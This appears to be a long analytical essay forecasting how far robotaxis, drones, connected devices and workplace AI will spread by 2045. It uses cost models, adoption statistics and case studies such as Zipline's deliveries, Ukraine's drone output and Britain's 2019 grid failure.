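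Shared vehicles offer a quicker route, because a robotaxi is in use for much more of the day than a private car. Waymo's California cars each drive about 60,000 miles a year, around 31,000 of them with a rider, while the average American vehicle drives about 11,000. About 53 million robotaxis could therefore cover half of the 3.3 trillion miles driven in the country each year. If each lasted 300,000 miles, factories would have to build fewer than 11 million replacements a year, well below the number of vehicles Americans buy now.

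The number of robotaxis would have to grow by about 65% a year to go from 4,000 to 53 million in nineteen years, far faster than the 37% a year at which cars, mobile phones and solar panels grew over similar periods. Most people also want to travel at the same times of day, so the fleet would need extra cars for those hours. And if almost half of the robotaxis' miles were still empty, total traffic would rise by about 46%, which many cities would not accept.

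By 2045 robotaxis will likely be common in most large American cities, because the technology already works in more than a dozen of them and only has to spread. Private and shared driverless vehicles together could plausibly do more than half of the country's driving by then, but this is unlikely because cars are replaced slowly and earlier promises have fallen short.

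## Drones: from remote control to autonomy

A drone is an aircraft with nobody on board. Flying one is in some ways easier to automate than driving, because the air just above the rooftops has no pedestrians, parked lorries or traffic lights. Factories now make millions of drones a year, while the largest robotaxi company has about 4,000 cars. But most of those drones need a remote pilot, so their number is a poor measure of how much flying is automated.

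People use the word "drone" for three things. A person steers a remotely piloted aircraft from a distance, usually using video from its camera. A programmed aircraft, such as a crop sprayer covering a field in strips, follows a route entered beforehand. An autonomous aircraft gets only a goal, such as an address, and its software chooses the path and changes it if something gets in the way. Many models can fly in all three ways, so it makes more sense to apply these categories to individual flights than to aircraft.

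### What the software does

Stabilisation was the first part of flying a drone to be automated. A four-rotor drone would tip over almost at once without constant correction, so sensors measure its tilt hundreds of times a second and a small computer adjusts the speed of each rotor, even in toys. Satellite navigation has also worked well for more than a decade. Avoiding obstacles is harder, because thin wires and bare branches barely show up in camera pictures. Recognising objects, such as telling a lawn from a covered swimming pool, depends on machine-learning models that make more mistakes in scenes unlike their training pictures.

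The number of aircraft one person can manage is a good measure of how much work this software saves. If each aircraft needs a person's attention for a fraction f of its flight, one operator can manage at most 1/f aircraft. Steering by hand takes all the pilot's attention, so the limit is one. If a drone needs help for 2% of its flight, the limit is 50, though a storm that forces all 50 to land at once would overwhelm the operator.

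This ratio is evidence of autonomy only when the drones have to deal with changing surroundings. In a light show, one computer can fly more than 10,000 drones, but they follow fixed routes through airspace closed to everyone else.

### Blood, groceries and crops

Zipline, an American company, began in 2016 by flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda. Nisingizwe and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of unmanned aerial vehicle (drone) delivery on blood product delivery time and wastage in Rwanda*, found that drone delivery was on average more than an hour faster than road transport. About two-thirds fewer blood products expired, because hospitals no longer had to keep large stocks.

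By July 2026, Zipline had made 2.5 million deliveries and was preparing a medical service with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group (Popa, 2026, *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic*). It had passed one million in April 2024, so it averaged about 1,800 deliveries a day over the following 27 months.

Zipline's next target, shared with Uber, is a million drone deliveries a day, as Chen (2026) reported in *Uber aims for 1 million daily drone deliveries with Zipline partnership*. *Uber wants a million autonomous drone deliveries a day* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the deadline as the end of 2029. Even if Zipline was making 5,000 a day in July 2026, it would need to grow 200-fold in under three and a half years, doubling every five or six months. Waymo's record with its 2018 target is a reason to doubt that it will.

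Investors are still funding a large expansion. Zipline raised $1.5 billion in November at a valuation of $21.5 billion, according to *Zipline raises $1.5bn to expand US drone delivery network* (The STAT Trade Times, 2026). *Walmart Expands Nation's Largest Retail Drone Delivery Operation* (Ohlemeier, 2026) reports that Walmart is adding 300 Zipline sites. To make a million deliveries in a twelve-hour day, 300 sites would each have to launch a drone every 13 seconds, so the target requires many more sites.

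Wing, Alphabet's drone company, is also expanding with Walmart. They plan to serve nearly 20 American metropolitan areas and reach more than 40 million people by 2027, according to UAS Magazine's *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service*. That figure, about 12% of the US population, includes everyone who could order, whether or not they do.

Farming is a larger and less noticed use. DJI, the biggest Chinese drone maker, estimated that farmers were using about 400,000 of its agricultural drones at the end of 2024. A spraying drone flies a programmed route over an empty field. It replaces a tractor or a worker carrying a backpack sprayer, but someone still has to stand nearby to refill the tank and change the battery.

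Inspection could change more if regulators allow drones to fly out of the operator's sight. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) lists inspection, emergency response and logistics among the uses that new American rules could open up. If an inspector has to keep the drone in sight and can see it for a kilometre in each direction, checking 100 kilometres of power line takes 50 stops. Without that requirement, the inspector could stay in an office and the drone would need to land only to recharge.

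### Rules for flying out of sight

American rules normally require a drone's pilot to keep it in view. Companies that want to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) have needed waivers. AUVSI, the drone industry's association, argues in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that this piecemeal system has kept services small. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general rule, Part 108, in August 2025. It would cover low-altitude work such as deliveries, farming and inspection, but not carrying people, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025).

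The law gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final Part 108 rule. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that, four days before the deadline, the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, which had received it in July.

The main dispute is over which aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone, although not near airports or in the busiest airspace. The pilot of a small aeroplane may not see a drone in time to avoid it. The FAA reopened public comments on this point in January, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions. Aviation Week's *Waypoint* (2026) reports that industry officials describe the rule as a starting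 point for commercial growth.

The European Union already has common rules for drones. An operator that wants to fly one beyond the pilot's sight usually sends its national authority an assessment of the risks to people on the ground and in other aircraft. A company with a strong safety record can get a certificate that lets it approve its own flights.

China has moved faster in some respects. Since 2024, people there have been able to fly small drones below 120 metres in most uncontrolled areas without seeking approval for each flight, though they still need it to drop goods or fly a swarm. In March 2025, regulators licensed two companies to carry paying passengers in pilotless aircraft, which Part 108 would not allow.

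### What a delivery would cost

The cost of one delivery can be written as:

C = w / (nd) + k

Here w is an operator's hourly cost, n is the number of drones per operator, d is the number of deliveries each drone makes per hour, and k is all other costs per delivery. Suppose an operator costs $40 an hour, each drone makes three deliveries an hour, and k is $4, made up of $1.50 for the drone, $1 for a shop worker's time to load it, and $1.50 for batteries, repairs, insurance and the site.

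| Aircraft per operator | Operator's cost per parcel | Total cost per parcel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13.33 | $17.33 |
| 10 | $1.33 | $5.33 |
| 50 | $0.27 | $4.27 |

Going from one aircraft to ten saves $12 a parcel, but going from ten to fifty saves only about another dollar. Beyond ten aircraft, a company would gain more from cheaper aircraft and faster loading than from better autonomy.

At $25 an hour, a courier with a car who makes two and a half deliveries an hour costs $10 per delivery. Drone delivery is much cheaper than that with ten aircraft per operator. But a van and driver costing $60 an hour can deliver 20 parcels an hour, for $3 each, and drone delivery costs more than that even with fifty aircraft per operator. On these assumptions, drones should take over hot meals and urgent medicines long before ordinary parcels.

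### What holds civilian drones back

Weight is the hardest limit to overcome. If a drone's total weight doubles and its rotors stay the same size, it needs 2.8 times the power to hover. Batteries store only about a fiftieth as much energy per kilogram as petrol. Wings reduce the power needed in forward flight, but a drone still has to hover or slow down to deliver. Most delivery models therefore carry only a few kilograms.

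Noise becomes a problem as a drone delivery service grows. If fifty drones each made three deliveries an hour from one shop's car park, the neighbours would hear five take-offs or landings a minute. In College Station, Texas, residents complained about the noise of Amazon's drones, and the company stopped flying there in 2025.

Popular AI argues that the hard part of the Uber plan is now the drop-off rather than the aircraft, because drones must leave orders in widely varying yards, shared courtyards and apartment buildings. About a quarter of American homes are flats. Bad weather also grounds drones, so a restaurant that relies on them still needs couriers on call.

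Safety and liability become harder to manage as the number of deliveries grows. If one flight in 100,000 ended in a crash, Zipline would have had about 25 crashes in its first 2.5 million deliveries. At a million deliveries a day, it would have ten crashes a day, many of them over houses. *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) describes how fears about safety already conflict with the promise of Part 108. With no pilot to blame, a company would have to pay for the damage, and insurers would set their prices accordingly.

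### Drone production in Ukraine and Russia

War has removed most of these limits. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, said in July 2026 that the country was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). People had doubted his first pledge of one million, made at the end of 2023. Most of the drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, small aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles and usually loses on the first mission. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) estimates that 8 to 9 million FPVs were made that year, which fits Zelensky's total.

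Figures for Russia come mostly from Ukraine, its enemy, and are less certain. Ukraine's top commander, Oleksandr Syrsky, said Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPVs in 2026, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026). RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported that, according to Ukraine's General Staff, this was 3 million more than in 2025, which implies a 2025 total of about 4 million. But the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, puts Russia's 2025 output at around 2 million.

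Russian drone production was 117% higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, according to Ukrainian News' *Russia sharply increases drone production* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. As a rough check, if output grew that fast all year, Russia would make about 4.3 million FPVs based on the Institute's figure, well short of the plan, or 9 million based on the General Staff's. Actual output could be anywhere between, but all of these numbers mean millions of aircraft and very fast growth.

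*Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports that Russia has also ordered more than 100,000 drones in 2026, which Ukrainian military intelligence regards as a way to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. The FPV total is far higher, so this figure must count other types of drone.

Output rose this quickly because a government bought the drones and did not need them to last. At an assumed $500 each, 10 million drones would cost $5 billion, roughly 2.5% of Ukraine's annual GDP. A delivery company, by contrast, has to persuade customers to pay and needs each drone to land safely thousands of times.

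The war is still useful evidence of how fast factories can build robots. Building ten million four-rotor drones a year takes 40 million electric motors, about a fifth of the 210 million actuators that humanoid makers would need in 2045 if their production grew 30% a year. A drone motor is much simpler than a humanoid actuator because it has no gears, but a country at war built up that supply in under three years.

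### How autonomous the weapons are

Mass production of drones did not depend on autonomy. If each drone takes an hour of a pilot's time, flying 10 million of them would take about 5,000 full-time pilots a year, and an army can find that many people. The General Staff also says that Ukraine makes tens of thousands of uncrewed ground vehicles a year and is replacing soldiers with them, but that does not show that the vehicles operate autonomously.

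Drone makers use "autonomous" loosely. It can mean that software steers a drone to a target a person has chosen, or that software chooses the target. It is hard for outsiders to check which of these a drone does. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone able to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that the drone had ever chosen a target by itself, and the head of its manufacturer later said it could attack only on an operator's command.

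Armies have used drones that strike independently in a few cases, but not widely, according to activists cited in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The second claim is more convincing, because the activists campaign against these weapons and have little reason to play down their use. However, armies may keep such uses secret, in which case the true number is higher.

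### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted binding rules by the end of 2026. Before a conference in Geneva in November, Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

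The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member countries can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding.

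Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Neither the United States nor Russia joined the landmine treaty. A similar treaty might make autonomous weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the countries most determined to develop them.

### What the trend supports for 2045

Military drone production cannot keep growing at its recent rate. Ukraine went from a pledge of one million drones to an output of 10 million in about two and a half years, and repeating that tenfold rise at the same pace until 2045 would give roughly 400 trillion drones a year. Output will level off when armies have as many drones as they can use, and it could fall sharply when the war ends. But the factories and designs will remain, so large armies will likely depend on drones by 2045. Some armies will probably also let software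 choose targets without a person approving each strike, since radio links can fail and no treaty forbids it.

Civilian delivery has much further to go. If Zipline makes 5,000 deliveries a day now and grows 37% a year, the rate at which cars, mobile phones and solar panels grew, it will make about 2 million a day in 2045. Growth of 50% a year would give about 11 million. Americans receive roughly 60 million parcels a day, so even if all the flights were in the United States, they would equal 3% of that number at the lower growth rate and 18% at the higher one. Drone delivery will likely be an ordinary service in many suburbs by 2045, but vans will probably still bring most parcels, with or without a driver.

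## Sensors and connected devices

Most drones still need a pilot, but billions of simpler devices run continuously without an operator. The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of objects other than phones and computers that send or receive data over a network, such as electricity meters, doorbells, lamps and price labels on shop shelves. IoT devices outnumber industrial robots by about 4,000 to one.

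### From a reading to an action

A system that protects a house from a burst pipe has four parts:

1. A sensor on the cellar floor detects water.
2. A network carries the reading to the owner's router and on to a company's computers.
3. Software compares the reading with a rule, such as "wet for more than ten seconds".
4. An actuator, here a small motor, closes the main water valve.

Many IoT systems lack the fourth part. Without the motor, the software can only send an alert to a phone, and someone has to go home and turn off the water.

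No major count separates devices that act from devices that only report, but the largest groups suggest that most only pass on information. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) forecasts that shelf labels, televisions and smart speakers will be among the most common devices in 2035. Salivio (2026), in *Enterprise IoT hits USD $324bn as AI drives autonomy*, reported that analysts expect the next phase of growth to come from moving beyond monitoring, which implies that monitoring is still the main use in industry.

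### Twenty-one billion devices

The world had 21.1 billion connected IoT devices at the end of 2025, 13% more than a year earlier, according to the research firm IoT Analytics (2026). The firm's definition excludes smartphones, tablets and laptops (IoT Analytics, 2018). Two other counts from the mobile industry appear in *IoT connections outlook*, by the Swedish network equipment maker Ericsson, and *IoT market outlook to 2035*, by GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association.

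| Who counted | Devices in 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IoT Analytics | 21.1 billion | 39 billion in 2030 |
| Transforma Insights | 21 billion | 48 billion in 2035 |
| Ericsson | 22.3 billion | 47.1 billion in 2031 |
| GSMA Intelligence | about 28 billion | 52.9 billion in 2035 |

The last 2025 figure is worked back from GSMA Intelligence's forecast of 40.8 billion for 2030, at its stated growth of 8% a year.

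The first three totals are similar, but their components differ more. Transforma Insights counts 2.4 billion devices on mobile phone networks and Ericsson counts 4.5 billion, so the two firms' totals are close partly by luck. GSMA Intelligence expects businesses to own 65% of connections in 2030, while IoT Analytics puts their share at 45% now. Even if a total were off by a third, that would affect a 2045 projection much less than the choice of growth rate.

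### Why 50 billion devices did not arrive by 2020

The best-known forecast for connected devices was far too high. In Ericsson's *CEO to shareholders* (2010), Hans Vestberg, then head of the company, spoke of 50 billion connections by 2020. *The Internet of Things* (Evans, 2011), a paper for the network company Cisco, gave the same number.

Both forecasts included phones and computers, so they should be compared with all connected devices. There were 21.7 billion in 2020, including 11.7 billion IoT devices, according to IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020). The forecasts were 2.3 times the actual number. If phones and computers stay at about 10 billion and IoT devices keep growing at 13% a year, the total will reach 50 billion around 2030, ten years later than forecast.

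Cisco's forecast also started from a doubtful number for 2010. Evans took an estimate of 500 million devices in 2003 and a finding that the internet doubled in size every 5.32 years. Together, these give 0.5 billion × 2^(7/5.32), or about 1.2 billion devices, for 2010, and 4.6 billion for 2020. But Evans used 12.5 billion for 2010, citing the rapid spread of smartphones and tablets. That was more than six devices for each of the 2 billion people online.

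Most of the shortfall was in devices with their own mobile connection. According to Hunn in *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion*, Ericsson's forecast of 50 billion devices included about 20 billion of these. The actual number did not pass 2 billion until around 2021, so these devices account for roughly 18 billion of the 28 billion shortfall.

A connection is cheap, but for most objects it isn't worth much either. Operators earned an average of €0.31 a month from each IoT connection in 2025, 7% less than the year before (Advanced Television, *Cellular IoT connectivity revenues at €14.5bn in 2025*, 2026). At that rate, a €100 visit from a technician would cost as much as 27 years of connection. A billion devices with ten-year batteries would also need about 270,000 battery replacements a day. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why the Internet of Things still matters for businesses*,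 argues that low-power networks now have a billion connections, but businesses still have to turn them into services that justify their cost.

Incompatible systems raise the cost further. Computer Weekly's *Cellular IoT reached new heights in 2025* (2026) describes a market split into multiple ecosystems. If a building has ten systems that each use a different data format, engineers may need up to 45 translators, one for every pair, but a common standard would reduce that to ten at most.

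Security and privacy problems gave buyers more reasons to hesitate. In 2016 a malicious program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, recorders and routers, mostly by trying factory passwords. Attackers used some of them to overwhelm the servers of a company that directs internet traffic, which made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many people. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, of letting staff watch customers' private videos. Nobody has measured how many sales such cases prevented, but price and usefulness probably mattered more, since consumers still own more than half of all IoT devices.

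Experts who stood to gain from enthusiastic predictions were also more likely to make them, according to a survey of more than 1,600 experts reported in IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016). Analysts also had to work from sales figures, which include devices that are never connected. One analyst estimated that perhaps only half of the internet-capable gadgets in cars were ever connected.

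More data did not always make forecasts more accurate. In 2018 IoT Analytics forecast 21.5 billion IoT devices for 2025, which was almost exactly right. Two years later it raised the forecast to 30.9 billion, which was 46% too high. Ericsson's 2019 forecast of smartphone subscriptions in 2025 was within 1% of the actual number, according to IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026). Most people who wanted a smartphone already had one by 2019, so the ceiling of the S-curve was easy to see. The ceiling for IoT devices is harder to estimate because nobody knows how many objects are worth connecting.

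### What sensors add to automation

Sensors supply training data for machine learning. A company that records the vibration of 10,000 pumps until some of them break can train a model to predict the next failure. Recordings of people's movements help train robots in a similar way.

Sensors also let a machine detect what is around it. A driverless car carries its own cameras and radar, but sensors elsewhere can provide some of the information it needs. IEEE Techblog reports that Ericsson has developed a system that uses mobile phone masts to detect drones from reflected radio signals, with the first small commercial pilots due in 2027. The system adds sensing to an existing network, so counting devices would miss much of the gain.

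When software has both sensors and actuators, it can run a whole site. On a farm, it can read soil probes and open irrigation valves. In a warehouse, it can use scanner data to direct the carts that bring shelves to the packers. In both cases it measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts on the difference.

### Britain's power grid on 9 August 2019

The British power grid does this on a national scale. After a failure one evening, National Grid ESO, which then balanced supply and demand, published an unusually exact record of it in its *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019*.

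Britain's large generators turn in step, at a frequency of 50 hertz (cycles per second). They slow down when demand exceeds supply, so a meter at any wall socket can measure the balance of the whole grid. Batteries and power stations with the right contracts respond automatically. In simplified form, a battery's output follows the rule:

P = k(50 − f)

Here f is the measured frequency, P is the extra power, and k sets how strongly the battery responds. If k is 100 megawatts per hertz, the battery supplies an extra 20 megawatts without human approval when the frequency falls to 49.8 hertz.

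At 16:52 lightning struck a power line north of London. Almost at once the Hornsea offshore wind farm lost most of its output, a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station stopped, and many small generators disconnected themselves. The initial loss was 1.131 gigawatts. The frequency falls at a rate of:

f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power, and E is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines, then about 210 gigawatt-seconds. This gives 50 × 1.131 / 420, or 0.135 hertz per second. Unchecked, the frequency would have dropped by a full hertz in about seven seconds, before an engineer could have phoned a power station.

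| Time after the lightning | What happened | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | The frequency stopped falling at 49.1 hertz | Batteries and power stations, automatically |
| 58 seconds | A gas turbine at Little Barford also stopped | Protection equipment |
| 76 seconds | The frequency reached 48.8 hertz, and substations cut off about 1.1 million customers | Automatic relays |
| Under 5 minutes | The frequency returned to 50 hertz | Control-room engineers, who ordered more generation |
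| About 45 minutes | All customers had power again | Staff at the regional network companies |

The automatic equipment disconnected about 5% of demand to keep the other 95% supplied. People did the slower work of finding more power and deciding when it was safe to reconnect customers.

The trains took longer to recover. About 60 trains in and around London shut down because their software treated a frequency below 49 hertz as a fault, although the overhead wires still carried power. Drivers could restart only about half of them. The rest needed a technician with a laptop, and some passengers waited for hours.

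### What happens when the software stops

The British failure began with lightning, but faulty software can cause a similar failure without physical damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then airlines, hospitals, banks and shops had stopped or slowed, and technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

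Connected devices can fail together because many rely on the same few data centres. On 20 October 2025, Amazon's cloud service broke down after two automated programs interfered with each other and left an important internet address blank. The automation could not repair the error, so engineers fixed it by hand. Meanwhile, doorbells and voice assistants stopped working in many homes, and some people could not adjust the temperature of their internet-connected beds.

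The CrowdStrike update caused widespread disruption although it hit less than 1% of Windows computers, so device counts can understate dependence. They are still good evidence of it, because organisations that install automatic equipment rarely keep paying for the old method. For example, a utility that has connected every meter has no reason to employ enough meter readers to return to manual readings. By this measure, rich countries already depend heavily on automated systems, and such systems are likely to dominate society worldwide by 2045, in the sense that society will depend on them.

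### The count in 2045

The number of IoT devices grew by an average of 12.5% a year from 2020 to 2025, close to the latest yearly rate of 13%. The table shows how many devices there would be by the end of 2045 if the number grew from 21.1 billion in 2025 at that rate or at half that rate. The world may have 9.5 billion people by then.

| Yearly growth | Devices in 2045 | Devices per person |
|---|---|---|
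| 13% | 243 billion | 26 |
| 6.5% | 74 billion | 8 |

The higher figure is hard to believe. Sales reached about 5 billion devices in 2025, according to Transforma Insights, and roughly half of those replaced old ones. If devices wore out at the same rate, 13% annual growth would require sales of about 55 billion in 2045, or nearly six per person.

The forecasters also expect growth to slow. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) explains that after 2030 fewer unconnected objects will be worth connecting. If GSMA Intelligence's 5% growth rate for the early 2030s continued, its count would reach 86 billion in 2045, so the lower row of the table is the better guide.

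Even 74 billion devices in 2045 would put automation in most places. The world now has about 2.6 devices per person, spread unevenly. Transforma Insights attributes 35% to China and just over 20% each to Europe and North America, which leaves less than one per person for everyone else. If those shares stayed the same, the rest of the world would have about 2.5 per person in 2045, close to today's world average. Dominance by presence is therefore likely by then, even if robots remain rare, though many of the devices will be hidden in walls and cupboards.

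The same numbers are much less useful for estimating how much labour the devices replace. Suppose 30 million homes each need four meter readings a year, and one worker can read 300 meters a day. Connected meters would replace only about 1,800 full-time workers, or one for every 16,500 meters. If all 21 billion devices saved labour at that rate, they would do the work of about 1.3 million people, compared with 3.5 billion workers worldwide. Some devices save far more labour than a meter, but many, such as televisions, save none.

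Device numbers are also weak evidence about control. Nobody could have overruled the relays in the 76 seconds before the British blackout, but engineers had chosen the 48.8 hertz threshold beforehand, and people could change the system afterwards. Ofgem, the energy regulator, obtained £10.5 million in payments from companies involved, and network companies paid the owners of thousands of small generators to change the settings that had made the generators disconnect.

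## From ability to everyday use: how fast firms and households adopt

Adoption is the third step from a trend to a society dominated by AI and robots. Once capable machines are on sale, firms and households still have to buy them and change their routines to use them. This took decades with earlier inventions, so a machine that engineers perfect in 2035 could still be rare in 2045.

### Why use trails ability

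Firms usually give a task to a machine only when it costs no more than paying a person. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), two Stanford economists use this condition, which can be rearranged as:

r / ψₖ ≤ w / ψₗ

Here r is the machine's hourly cost, w is the hourly wage, and ψₖ and ψₗ are how much of the task the machine and the person finish in an hour. Suppose a robot costs $6 an hour, including repairs and supervision, and works half as fast as a person, so replacing an hour of human work costs $12. An American warehouse that pays $20 an hour would buy the robot, but one in a poorer country that pays $3 would not. Most of the world's workers live in low- and middle-income countries, so machines that save money in the United States may not do so for most employers.

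Households make a similar comparison. At today's average price of $24,000, a humanoid that lasted five years would cost $4,800 a year. A family that pays a cleaner $25 an hour for four hours a week spends $5,200 a year, so it would save $400 if the robot did all the cleaner's work. But most families do their own cleaning, and they would have to decide that the time the robot saved them was worth $4,800 a year.

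Old equipment delays adoption further. Owners of working machines compare the full price of a new one with only the running cost of the old one, so they often keep the old one until it breaks.

The law can also keep people in a job that a machine could do. A hospital is liable for its software's mistakes, so it may pay a doctor to check every result, which uses up part of the saving. Some tasks require a licence. If only a licensed engineer may sign a drawing, an engineer still has to sign it even when a program made it in seconds. Rules can also limit how many people enter a specialty, and the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) gives medical residencies as an example.

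### How long earlier machines took

Reorganisation has probably caused the longest delays. A nineteenth-century factory had one steam engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. When electricity came, many owners replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which saved them little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This rearrangement required new buildings, new jobs and years of experiment.

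According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830. That was about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

Three American examples give a rough range for these lags:

| Technology | Starting point | Halfway point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | First central power station, 1882 | Half of factory machine power, about 1920 | 38 |
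| Tractors on farms | First petrol tractor, 1892 | About half of farms, 1950 | 58 |
| Computers at home | First mass-market models, 1977 | Half of households, 2000 | 23 |

Business computers were also slow to raise productivity. Companies could buy them from 1951, but American productivity growth did not pick up until about 1995.

If AI took as long as these three technologies, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it would reach its halfway point in 2060, 2080 or 2045. The range is so wide partly because the delays had different causes. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) found that ordinary costs could explain the slow spread of tractors. Early models were poor and farm wages were low, so it made sense for many farmers to keep their horses. On this account, a machine that is good and cheap from the start should spread much faster.

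### AI at work in 2026

A quarter of American businesses now use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

Other surveys give different numbers because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of workers worked at a firm that used some kind of AI. All three can be roughly right because most American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of the workforce and use AI the most.

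AI's dominance at work depends more on how often people use it than on whether they have tried it. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page reports that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in August 2026, but only 16% used it daily. Daily use was 4% in 2023, according to *AI at Work, Quantified*, and 10% in August 2025, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. If it keeps rising by six percentage points a year, half of employees will use AI daily by 2032. If it instead follows an S-curve through the August 2025 and August 2026 figures, with a ceiling of 100%, it will reach half of employees in 2029.

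We can learn little from these dates about who does the work, though, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a day counts as a daily user. Hours are a better measure. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 9% of workers say AI saves them eight or more hours a week. This group accounts for more than half of all the hours saved. If its members save ten hours each on average, that is 0.9 hours when averaged over all workers. Since this is more than half the total, the total would be less than 1.8 hours per worker, or under 5% of a 38-hour week.

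Electric motors supplied about 5% of American factory power in 1899 and half of it about 21 years later. If AI's share of work grew at the same pace from 5% today, it would reach half in about 2047. The comparison is rough, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, but it implies that AI is much nearer the start of its spread than the 53% figure suggests.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey, found a similar pattern in companies. Eighty per cent said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% saw any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Part of the gap may come from how workers use the time they save. An accountant who finishes a report an hour early raises the firm's profit only if the firm finds a good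 use for that hour or pays for fewer hours.

Most firms that use AI have added it to existing jobs without redesigning them, much as early factory owners connected electric motors to their old drive shafts. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, 66% of firms using AI did so only to help people with tasks. Gallup found that 14% of employees at organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

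### What has happened to jobs

AI has had a small effect on employment so far. The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million total layoffs and dismissals a month across the country. The count leaves out jobs that firms never fill. It may also include cuts that managers would have made anyway, since blaming AI makes a company look better than blaming weak sales.

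Goldman's own model, which is meant to include the missing jobs, estimated the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. At that rate AI would remove 2.5 million American jobs by 2045, or 1.6% of today's total. If the monthly loss grew by 30% a year instead, the total would be about 64 million, or 40%. We cannot tell from three years of small figures which projection is closer.

Young workers may be affected first. A Stanford study cited in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below a comparison level. This is consistent with firms cutting hiring before they cut staff. In August, Goldman still described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

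Managers expected AI to lead to more job cuts than it has. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents thought AI would shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had (McKinsey, *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*). The cuts may come later, because companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns, according to Goldman economist Joseph Briggs. Goldman estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers*). The next recession will therefore be a better test of how AI affects jobs than the past three years.

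The wider economy has not changed course either. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* follows twelve measures that should rise if AI starts to drive explosive growth. In mid-2026 it rated seven as neutral, three as mild evidence and two as strong evidence. The two strong ones were the share of income that goes to owners of capital and the share of business assets in software and research, both of which had been rising since long before ChatGPT.

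### The case for change over decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread about as slowly as electricity did. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, separates four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and society reorganizes around that use. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not make the later stages equally fast.

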